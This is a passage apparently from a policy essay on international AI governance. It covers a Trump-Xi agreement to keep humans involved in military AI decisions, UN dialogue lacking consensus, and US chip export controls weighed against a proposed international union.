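Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is close to Deudney's wish for slower and more widely shared decisions, but it does not require several authorities to take part, so a president acting alone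 would satisfy it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An inspector would also find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

Talks at the United Nations have included more countries but produced less agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and is preparing a second. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set those safeguards.

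Meanwhile, the United States uses chip controls to hold China back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. A union would need to track many of the same chips, but its limits would bind the United States too. China has little reason to accept chips as the controlled material while the United States alone sets the rules. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
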